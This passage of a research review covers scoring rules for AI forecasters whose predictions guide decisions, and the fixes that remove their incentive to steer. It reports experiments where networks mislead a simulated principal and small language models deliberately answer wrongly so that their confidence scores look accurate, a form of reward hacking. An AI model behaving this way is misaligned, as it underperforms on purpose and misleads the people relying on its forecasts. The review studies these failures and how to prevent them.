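The theorem covers any number of outcomes and any complete and consistent preferences. It is an equilibrium for every forecaster to report honestly on every action. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. Othman and Sandholm's result that no symmetric scoring rule works with the max decision rule does not apply here, because it concerns a single forecaster.

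Forecasters need not report honestly on rejected actions, but a rival limits how far their reports can be from the true chances. Suppose two actions have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.4, and one forecaster reports 0.1 for the second. Under the Brier rule, its rival could report slightly over 0.5 for that action, get it chosen, and expect to gain about 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. Only a report between 0.3 and 0.5 prevents the rival from gaining this way. If the chances were 0.5 and 0.25, a forecaster could safely report zero for the second action under the Brier rule, but no less than about 0.08 under the log rule.

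### Other ways of combining the forecasts

A principal may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson proves that averaging also works with two forecasters if the principal's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, as they do for any principal who maximizes expected utility. Under this axiom, a principal who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

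Averaging the forecasts can fail with three forecasters. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.6 for the first action and 0.55 for the second, but all three forecasters report zero for the first and 0.55 for the second. Even if one of them switches to the reports that most favour the first action, 1 and zero, the averages are 0.33 and 0.37, and the principal still takes the second action. No forecaster can therefore profit by correcting the false report alone. With two forecasters, one could report 0.6 and zero, and the principal would take the first action because the averages would be 0.3 and 0.275.

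The principal can also follow the advice of one forecaster picked at random without losing the guarantee. Under another rule, the principal takes any action on which the forecasters disagree, or the best action if they agree on everything. This makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium, which no deterministic rule can do with one forecaster. But Hudson warns that the slightest noise in the reports would then make the choice more or less arbitrary.

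The principal can also handle a long list of actions by dividing it in half, asking for forecasts of what will happen if it continues with each half, keeping the better half and repeating. This takes ten comparisons for a list of 1,000 actions. The forecasters can work out where each half will lead, so each comparison has the same incentives as a choice between two actions.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind can provide the guarantee for all complete and consistent preferences. The principal may add an amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, such as a fixed fee. The theorem doesn't cover divergence scoring, which uses several outcomes, or a bonus for success, which isn't symmetric. Hudson concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident when developers train predictive AI systems.

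### What if the rivals know different things?

The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose two actions have chances of success of 0.7 and 0.3. One forecaster knows both chances. The other is right about the first action but sincerely believes the second has a 0.8 chance. The informed forecaster honestly reports 0.3 for the second action and expects to gain 0.25 if it is taken. But if the principal believes the most favourable forecast, it still takes the second action, which is the worse one.

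If both forecasters reported what they believed, the average forecasts would be 0.7 for the first action and 0.55 for the second, so the principal would take the first. The informed forecaster would then expect to gain nothing. If it instead reports 0.3 for the first action, the average for that action falls to 0.5, the principal takes the second action, and the forecaster expects to gain 0.25 from its rival's mistake. A market trader has the same incentive. If the rival knows nothing and always reports 50 per cent, its score is constant, so the original preference for predictable outcomes returns.

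Hudson considers the assumption that both forecasters have the same knowledge less worrying when they are two copies of one AI model. The proof also requires each forecaster to treat the other's report as fixed. If each copy reasons that the other will submit the same report, both expect a score of zero whatever they report, and honesty has no advantage. Hudson's training experiments, described in a later section, include a version in which the two sets of forecasts differ slightly.

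A principal with two forecasters could also give them separate tasks. It would ask the first to recommend an action and pay it in proportion to how good the outcome is. It would then ask the second to predict the result of that action and pay it under an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule. The second forecaster has no say in the choice, so its expected score is highest when it reports what it believes. The division also keeps both forecasters honest when they know different things, which zero-sum scoring does not.

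Hudson's objection to paying for good outcomes applies to the first of these forecasters. But rating the one outcome that occurs may be easier than comparing probability distributions over thousands of possible outcomes, which zero-sum scoring requires the principal to do before acting. The clearest advantage of zero-sum scoring is that it works for principals who do not maximize expected utility.

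### Choosing at random and weighting the score

Chen and colleagues leave G in the score but stop the forecaster from influencing it. The principal gives every action some chance of being chosen, and divides the score by the chance of the action it took. Let πₐ be that chance. The forecaster's expected score is the sum over all actions of

πₐ × [G(pₐ) − d(pₐ, rₐ)]/πₐ = G(pₐ) − d(pₐ, rₐ).

The chances of the actions cancel out of the forecaster's expected score, so changing them has no effect on it. The expected score is the same as if the principal could take every action and score every row of the table. The total of the G terms is fixed, and any false row lowers the expected score.

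Suppose the principal takes the action with the higher reported chance 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time. For Othman and Sandholm's pair, the expected Brier scores are:

| | Honest report | Reporting 0.2 for the better action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the better action | 95% | 5% |
| Expected score without weights | −0.247 | −0.195 |
| Expected score with weights | −0.4375 | −0.5275 |

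Without the weights, the forecaster still gains by steering. With them, the lie costs 0.09, which is the divergence for the false row.

The same weights remove the incentive to misreport in the solar and wind market. The trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, whichever plant the company is likely to build. Reporting zero for wind would now reduce the trader's expected earnings by 0.32. The guarantee covers only traders who consider just their current trade, since a trader might still mislead others to correct them later.

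Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's mark by the chance it had. A student's expected total is then the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

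The principal doesn't have to announce its decision rule in advance. It can read the forecasts first and then give each action any probability above zero, as long as the forecasters expect it to weight the scores correctly. But it must know the probabilities it used. Boeken and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a principal who has to estimate them can obtain an unbiased weighted score. A traffic forecaster's audience, for example, chooses routes for reasons nobody can fully measure.

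### The cost of taking bad actions

In the example, the 5 per cent chance of taking the worse action lowers the principal's chance of success by only 0.0125. The loss is much greater if one of the actions could be catastrophic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a principal's promise to take such an action may not be credible. If the forecaster expects the principal to draw again whenever the catastrophic action comes up, it can lie about that action without risk.

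The principal can make the chance of a bad action as small as it likes, but the weights then become very large. An honest forecast of 0.25 has a Brier score of −0.5625 if the action succeeds. Dividing this by a chance of 5 per cent gives −11.25, and dividing it by a chance of one in a thousand gives −562.5. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that small chances make the rewards highly variable and expose the principal to large worst-case losses. Hudson adds that a machine learning system would need an enormous amount of training data to encounter actions this rare.

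Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market cannot avoid the problem, because no score is strictly proper for the traders unless every action has some chance of being chosen. With a single expert, the principal can give some actions no chance, but only for exceptional forecasts. Each of these has other forecasts arbitrarily close to it that require the principal to give every action a chance.

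With zero-sum scoring, the principal can limit the random choice to actions it finds acceptable. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions on how the action probabilities respond to the reports, the forecasters are honest about every action that might be chosen. The principal also ends up with the same action probabilities it would have set if it had known the truth. Dangerous actions can stay at zero probability, but this again requires the forecasters to share the same knowledge.

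### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

Wang and Pfeiffer avoid random choice by scoring the forecasters on something the principal will see whatever it decides. Suppose a company is choosing between two product lines and has its own imperfect test result for one of them. The forecasters predict the result, and the company scores them against it, then combines their forecasts with the result to choose a product line. The score still has a G term, but it depends on how predictable the test result was, which the decision can't change.

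In the simulations, the signal is positive two thirds of the time for an action that would succeed and one third of the time for one that would fail. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is p should therefore assign a probability of (1 + p)/3 to a positive signal. With three learning agents and two actions, the forecasts settled after about 5 million steps. The principal's decisions were then as good as those of a statistical model with access to all the signals.

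Imperfect signals weaken the incentive to be accurate. Understating an action's chance of success by 0.3 moves the signal forecast by only 0.1, so the Brier penalty is 0.01 instead of 0.09. The principal also has to know, or learn, how the signal relates to success, and the forecasters must not find out what the signal was. If the principal has no signal, it can pay one adviser a share of the profit to supply one, or check two advisers' signals against each other. Both methods fail if the advisers collude with the forecasters.

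| Method | What happens to G | What it requires | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated divergence | Drops out on average | Two or more independent results for each action taken | To steer towards familiar actions |
| Improvement on the previous forecast | Cancels | An earlier forecast | To steer towards the action with the worst earlier forecast |
| Zero-sum scoring | Cancels | Rivals with the same knowledge and a suitable decision rule | None, unless the rivals' knowledge differs |
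| Random choice with weights | Adds up to a fixed total | A known chance above zero for every action | None, if the principal keeps its promise |
| Proxy forecasts | Depends on the signal, not the action | An independent signal and no collusion | None to steer, but only a weak one to be accurate |

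## Has the preference for predictable outcomes appeared in trained systems?

The preference has appeared in small experiments whose training rewarded it. Hudson trained a network that learned to steer a simulated principal, and two other groups trained language models that gave up on answering questions correctly because a wrong answer was easier to predict than a right one. Only Hudson's experiment has a decision maker separate from the forecaster. The language models choose an answer themselves and then forecast whether it is correct, so they can reach a predictable outcome without misleading anyone.

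### A network that steers a simulated principal

Hudson's forecaster is a small neural network that takes eight numbers describing a situation and forecasts which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. A second network, with random weights, supplies the true probabilities. The simulated principal has randomly generated preferences and chooses by softmax, so it is more likely to choose actions that look better but is not certain to choose any of them. Hudson scores the forecaster with the log rule.

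Training changes the network's weights a little at a time in whichever direction raises the expected score. Let πₐ be the chance that the principal takes action a, and Sₐ the expected score of the forecast for that action. The overall expected score is the sum of πₐSₐ, so a small change in the weights alters it by

sum of πₐ × (change in Sₐ) + sum of Sₐ × (change in πₐ).

The first sum rewards better forecasts, and the second rewards moving the principal towards actions with a high expected score. Hudson's training includes both sums, but training on past records includes only the first, because a new forecast can't change what somebody has already done.

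Hudson measures accuracy with each action weighted by its chance of being chosen, and again with all actions weighted equally. The network's accuracy on chosen actions rose more than under any other training method compared. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. At about the same point, the principal's utility levelled off, while it kept rising for principals whose forecasters had no incentive to steer. The theory predicts this, since a false forecast about an action barely lowers the forecaster's expected score if the principal probably won't take that action.

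The problem also reinforced itself. A poor forecast for an action had a low expected score, so the second sum steered the principal away from that action more strongly. An update that corrected the forecast could even lower the overall score if it also made the action look more attractive.

Sₐ is the honest expected score minus the divergence, so the network scores higher by steering towards actions whose outcomes are easy to predict or actions it already forecasts well. The accuracy curves don't separate these two effects. The training procedure also used the exact formula for the principal's response, which a real forecaster would have to learn.

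Hudson saw no major changes in the result after replacing the log rule with the Brier rule, or after restricting the principal to actions with above-median expected utility.

### Preventing and unlearning the steering

Hudson also trained networks with zero-sum scores, using the network itself as the rival. In the "exact" version, the rival's forecasts are identical to the network's, and training treats them as fixed. The net score is then zero for every action, which removes the second sum from the formula above and leaves the first unchanged. The other version uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. It then scores each forecast against the other.

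Both versions produced statistically significant gains over the unprotected network in accuracy on chosen actions, accuracy across all actions, and the principal's utility. The dropout version matters because the theory of zero-sum scoring assumes that rivals have the same information, and here they disagreed a little. They still shared most of their information, so the test provides little evidence about rivals whose information differs substantially.

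In a second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. One method was to drop the second sum, which amounts to training on past data. Exact zero-sum training behaved almost identically, as the formula implies. The dropout version reduced steering faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the principal more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over dropping the second sum but not over exact zero-sum training.

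Removing the incentive may work slowly because the first sum multiplies each improvement by πₐ. If the network has made an action look so bad that the principal takes it only once in a thousand times, training puts very little weight on correcting the forecast for that action. Hudson suggests that slightly different forecasts help because the more accurate forecaster now gains when the principal takes the neglected action. In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2024, Hudson instead guessed that the principal tried a wider range of actions during training. Neither version tests its explanation.

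### When a model's own answer is the action

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. The answer corresponds to the action, and the confidence corresponds to the forecast of success. A model can always guarantee failure by writing nonsense, and if it then reports zero confidence, its forecast is honest and perfectly accurate.

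The main reward is the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer. If the stated confidence is q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². This is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, applied to answers. When a model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p², so raising p always raises the expected reward. A separate reward for following the required format has the same weight as the Brier term.

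For comparison, they replace the Brier score with the log score, so that a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). With this one-point reward for success, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a higher expected score than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65 per cent. As an earlier section showed, no finite reward for success fully removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose under the log score.

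Damani and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. Each problem has five possible results with hidden probabilities. The model sees between zero and five past draws and predicts the next one. If it is very unsure, the instructions also allow it to answer −1, which is never correct, with zero confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 of these problems.

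| Reward | Accuracy | Average Brier error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier score | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model trained with the log score answered −1 to nearly every problem, and a calculation suggests that this was the best policy. If all sets of hidden probabilities are equally likely, a result that has appeared m times in N draws has a chance of (m + 1)/(N + 5) of appearing next. Even after five identical draws, that chance is only 6/10, so giving up by answering −1 always earns more than guessing. On the same assumption, the best possible guesser would be right about 33 per cent of the time, so the Brier-trained model did about as well as possible.

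The instructions for this task told the model how to give up, but a model trained on HotpotQA found its own way to do so. HotpotQA is a set of reading questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. Damani and colleagues took a model that had reached 63.0 per cent accuracy through training on correctness alone, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it wrote empty or trivial answers. It gave these answers zero confidence, which earns a perfect Brier score when the answer is wrong.

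When the Brier reward applied only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, it no longer influenced the choice of answer, so accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent.

Rewarding correctness plus the log score did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for correctness plus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues conclude that a model may not exploit a reward that is exploitable in theory, and suspect that whether it does depends on the questions and the size of the model.

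### Which rewards made models give up

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later found the same failure on realistic questions, even when the reward included a point for correctness. The paper calls this failure confidence reward hacking, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its stated confidence will be accurate.

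They derive a simple test for whether a proper reward gives a model an incentive to give up. It gives none if, even at a stated confidence close to zero, a correct answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one. The expected reward for reporting confidence honestly then never falls as the chance of being right rises.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Giving up pays when the chance of being right is below |
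|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | never |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 0.5 |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 0.648 |
| Brier score alone | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 1 |
| Log score alone | ln q | ln(1 − q) | 1 |

Brier-1 is the main reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Brier-2 doubles the Brier term but still adds only one point for a correct answer, so giving up becomes worthwhile on difficult questions.

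Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on four sets of questions and Qwen 3 4B on two of them. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain math problems. In HotpotQA-Modified, some reading questions are missing one or both relevant paragraphs, so the model may have to rely on what it already knows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Model and questions | Correctness only | Log-1 | Brier-2 | Brier-1 |
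|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | 67.4 | 63.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | 65.7 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath-103K | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA-Modified | 42.0 | 9.5 | 28.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen 3, HotpotQA-Modified | 43.7 | 33.3 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen 3, DeepMath-103K | 45.3 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The Brier score alone and the log score alone reduced accuracy to 1 per cent or less in all six cases. Log-1 and Brier-2 reduced accuracy most where the model would otherwise have answered about 42 per cent of questions correctly, which is below both thresholds, and had little effect where it would have answered about two thirds correctly.

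Some models gave up selectively. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium ones keep one and hard ones keep neither.

| Model and reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3, correctness only | 66.6 | 43.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3, Log-1 | 62.8 | 26.3 | 10.5 |

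With the Log-1 reward, Qwen 3's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points on easy questions, but it lost half of its correct answers on hard ones. This may explain why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse with the same reward. Their HotpotQA test questions all came with both relevant paragraphs, so a model that gave up mainly on harder questions would have looked almost normal.

Tan and colleagues also used another language model to count how often Qwen 3 declined to answer. After Log-1 training it declined 7 per cent of the easy questions and 66 per cent of the hard ones. After training on correctness alone, the figures were 0.2 and 6 per cent.

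Even after training with Brier-1, Qwen 3 declined 25 per cent of the hard questions, about the same as before. The reward never favours giving up, but the expected gain from trying is small when the chance of success is low. An attempt that honestly reports a 20 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of only 0.04.

On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 2.5 had an average Brier error of 0.04 and answered 9.5 per cent of questions correctly after Log-1 training. After Brier-1 training, its error was 0.20 and it answered 41.7 per cent correctly. A developer who chose between the two models on calibration alone, as measured by Brier error, would pick the less accurate one.

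### Where models did not give up

On HotpotQA, Log-1 training lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy by only one percentage point. The model's average chance of being right was close to the threshold, and its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the Brier-1 model was more confident in the right one only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that puts its chance of being right at about 65 per cent on every question would gain little by giving up on some of them.

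This doesn't explain the BigMath results, where the models were much better at recognising their mistakes. Under Log-1, accuracy on the hard BigMath questions fell only from 32.3 to 27.5 per cent, even though the average chance of success was far below the threshold. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when models give up to future work.

The clearest exception is Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K, where Log-1 training produced the highest accuracy. A model that can solve almost 80 per cent of the problems gains less by giving up. But the comparison is unreliable because many responses broke the required format, distorting the accuracy figures for some of the rewards.

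Tan and colleagues also removed the log score's incentive to favour predictable outcomes by limiting the range of confidence and giving the score a smaller weight. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which they convert to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. This keeps the log penalty finite, so a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, is small enough. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 scored 43.3 per cent on DeepMath-103K, compared with zero under Log-1.

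A model trained with a reward that passes the theoretical test can still be much less accurate than one trained on correctness alone. One such reward is q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Qwen 2.5 scored 26.4 per cent on DeepMath-103K after training with this reward, compared with 42.4 per cent after training on correctness alone. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward rises with its chance of being right, but slowly at first, reaching only 0.02 at a chance of 20 per cent. The theory identifies the best policy for each reward, but training may not reach it.

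Tan and colleagues report that a third small model, Gemma 4 E2B, broadly fitted the theory on HotpotQA-Modified. All the language models in these two studies are small, so the results don't show how often a much larger model would give up. A larger model would be right more often, which would weaken the incentive to give up, but it might also be better at recognising the questions on which giving up would increase its reward.

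### Does training on past data remove the incentive?

Many forecasting models learn from records of past events. Changing the forecast cannot change a recorded outcome, so training can reduce the divergence but can't make the outcome more predictable. As in McCarthy's weather problem, a model trained this way has no direct incentive to steer outcomes. Hudson's training, by contrast, deliberately included that incentive.

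The same is true if developers repeatedly retrain a model on the outcomes that followed its last forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper rule, any forecast this process leaves unchanged must be honest. In an earlier example, raising a forecast by ten points raised the true chance by five, and the only honest forecast was 60 per cent. A forecaster that maximized its Brier score would announce 100 per cent. If a retrained model starts at 100 per cent, the event happens 80 per cent of the time, so its next forecast is 80. The following forecasts are 70 and 65, and later ones continue towards 60.

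Retraining doesn't always converge. In Hudson's hospital example, no forecast can be right, so a model retrained on the latest death rate would alternate between forecasts of 90 and 20 per cent. Hudson notes that with gradient descent, the forecast would instead fluctuate around the 70 per cent threshold.

Asking for a separate forecast for each action avoids this cycle but leaves the model without data on actions the company doesn't take. Suppose the true chances of profit are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but a new model starts with 0.3 for solar and 0.4 for wind. A company following the max rule builds wind farms, and each round of retraining confirms the 0.4. It never builds a solar plant, so retraining never corrects the 0.3. If the model had started with 0.9 for solar, the company would have built solar plants and the results would have corrected the forecast. This kind of error can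 cost the company as much as steering does, but it doesn't favor predictable outcomes.

### Four ways the incentive could return

Hudson describes four ways a forecaster could come to influence outcomes to improve its score, even if nobody trains it on the effects of its forecasts.

The first is search. A model might be designed to compare several possible reports and choose the one with the highest expected score, or it might learn to do this in training. If it can predict how the principal will respond to each report, the expected scores include the benefit of steering the principal.

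The second is selection. Developers sometimes train a population of models and keep the ones that score best, and customers may prefer the forecaster with the best record. As in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, selection by past score would favour a steering adviser over an honest one, even if the steering adviser began misreporting by accident.

The third is a change of setting. A model that tries to report the truth and one that tries to score well behave the same way on historical data, but they may behave differently once people act on their forecasts. In the 2024 version, Hudson specifies that this could happen if the model knows that it can influence the outcome. The developers could not tell from past accuracy which kind of model they had trained.

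The fourth is that developers might build powerful models without gradient-based training, so the argument about what gradients reward would no longer apply.

Hudson presents these as possibilities, and the experiments don't test any of them directly. In one robustness check, networks that learned from historical data before going through the training that rewards steering ended up much like the others, so the early training gave no lasting protection.

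Reinforcement learning, the method used in both language-model studies, can also create the incentive without anyone intending it. The model produces many responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlike Hudson's training, this doesn't require a formula for how a response affects the outcome. If a developer trained a forecaster this way and scored its reports only after a real principal had acted on them, reports that led the principal to more predictable actions would score higher on average, and training would make them more common.
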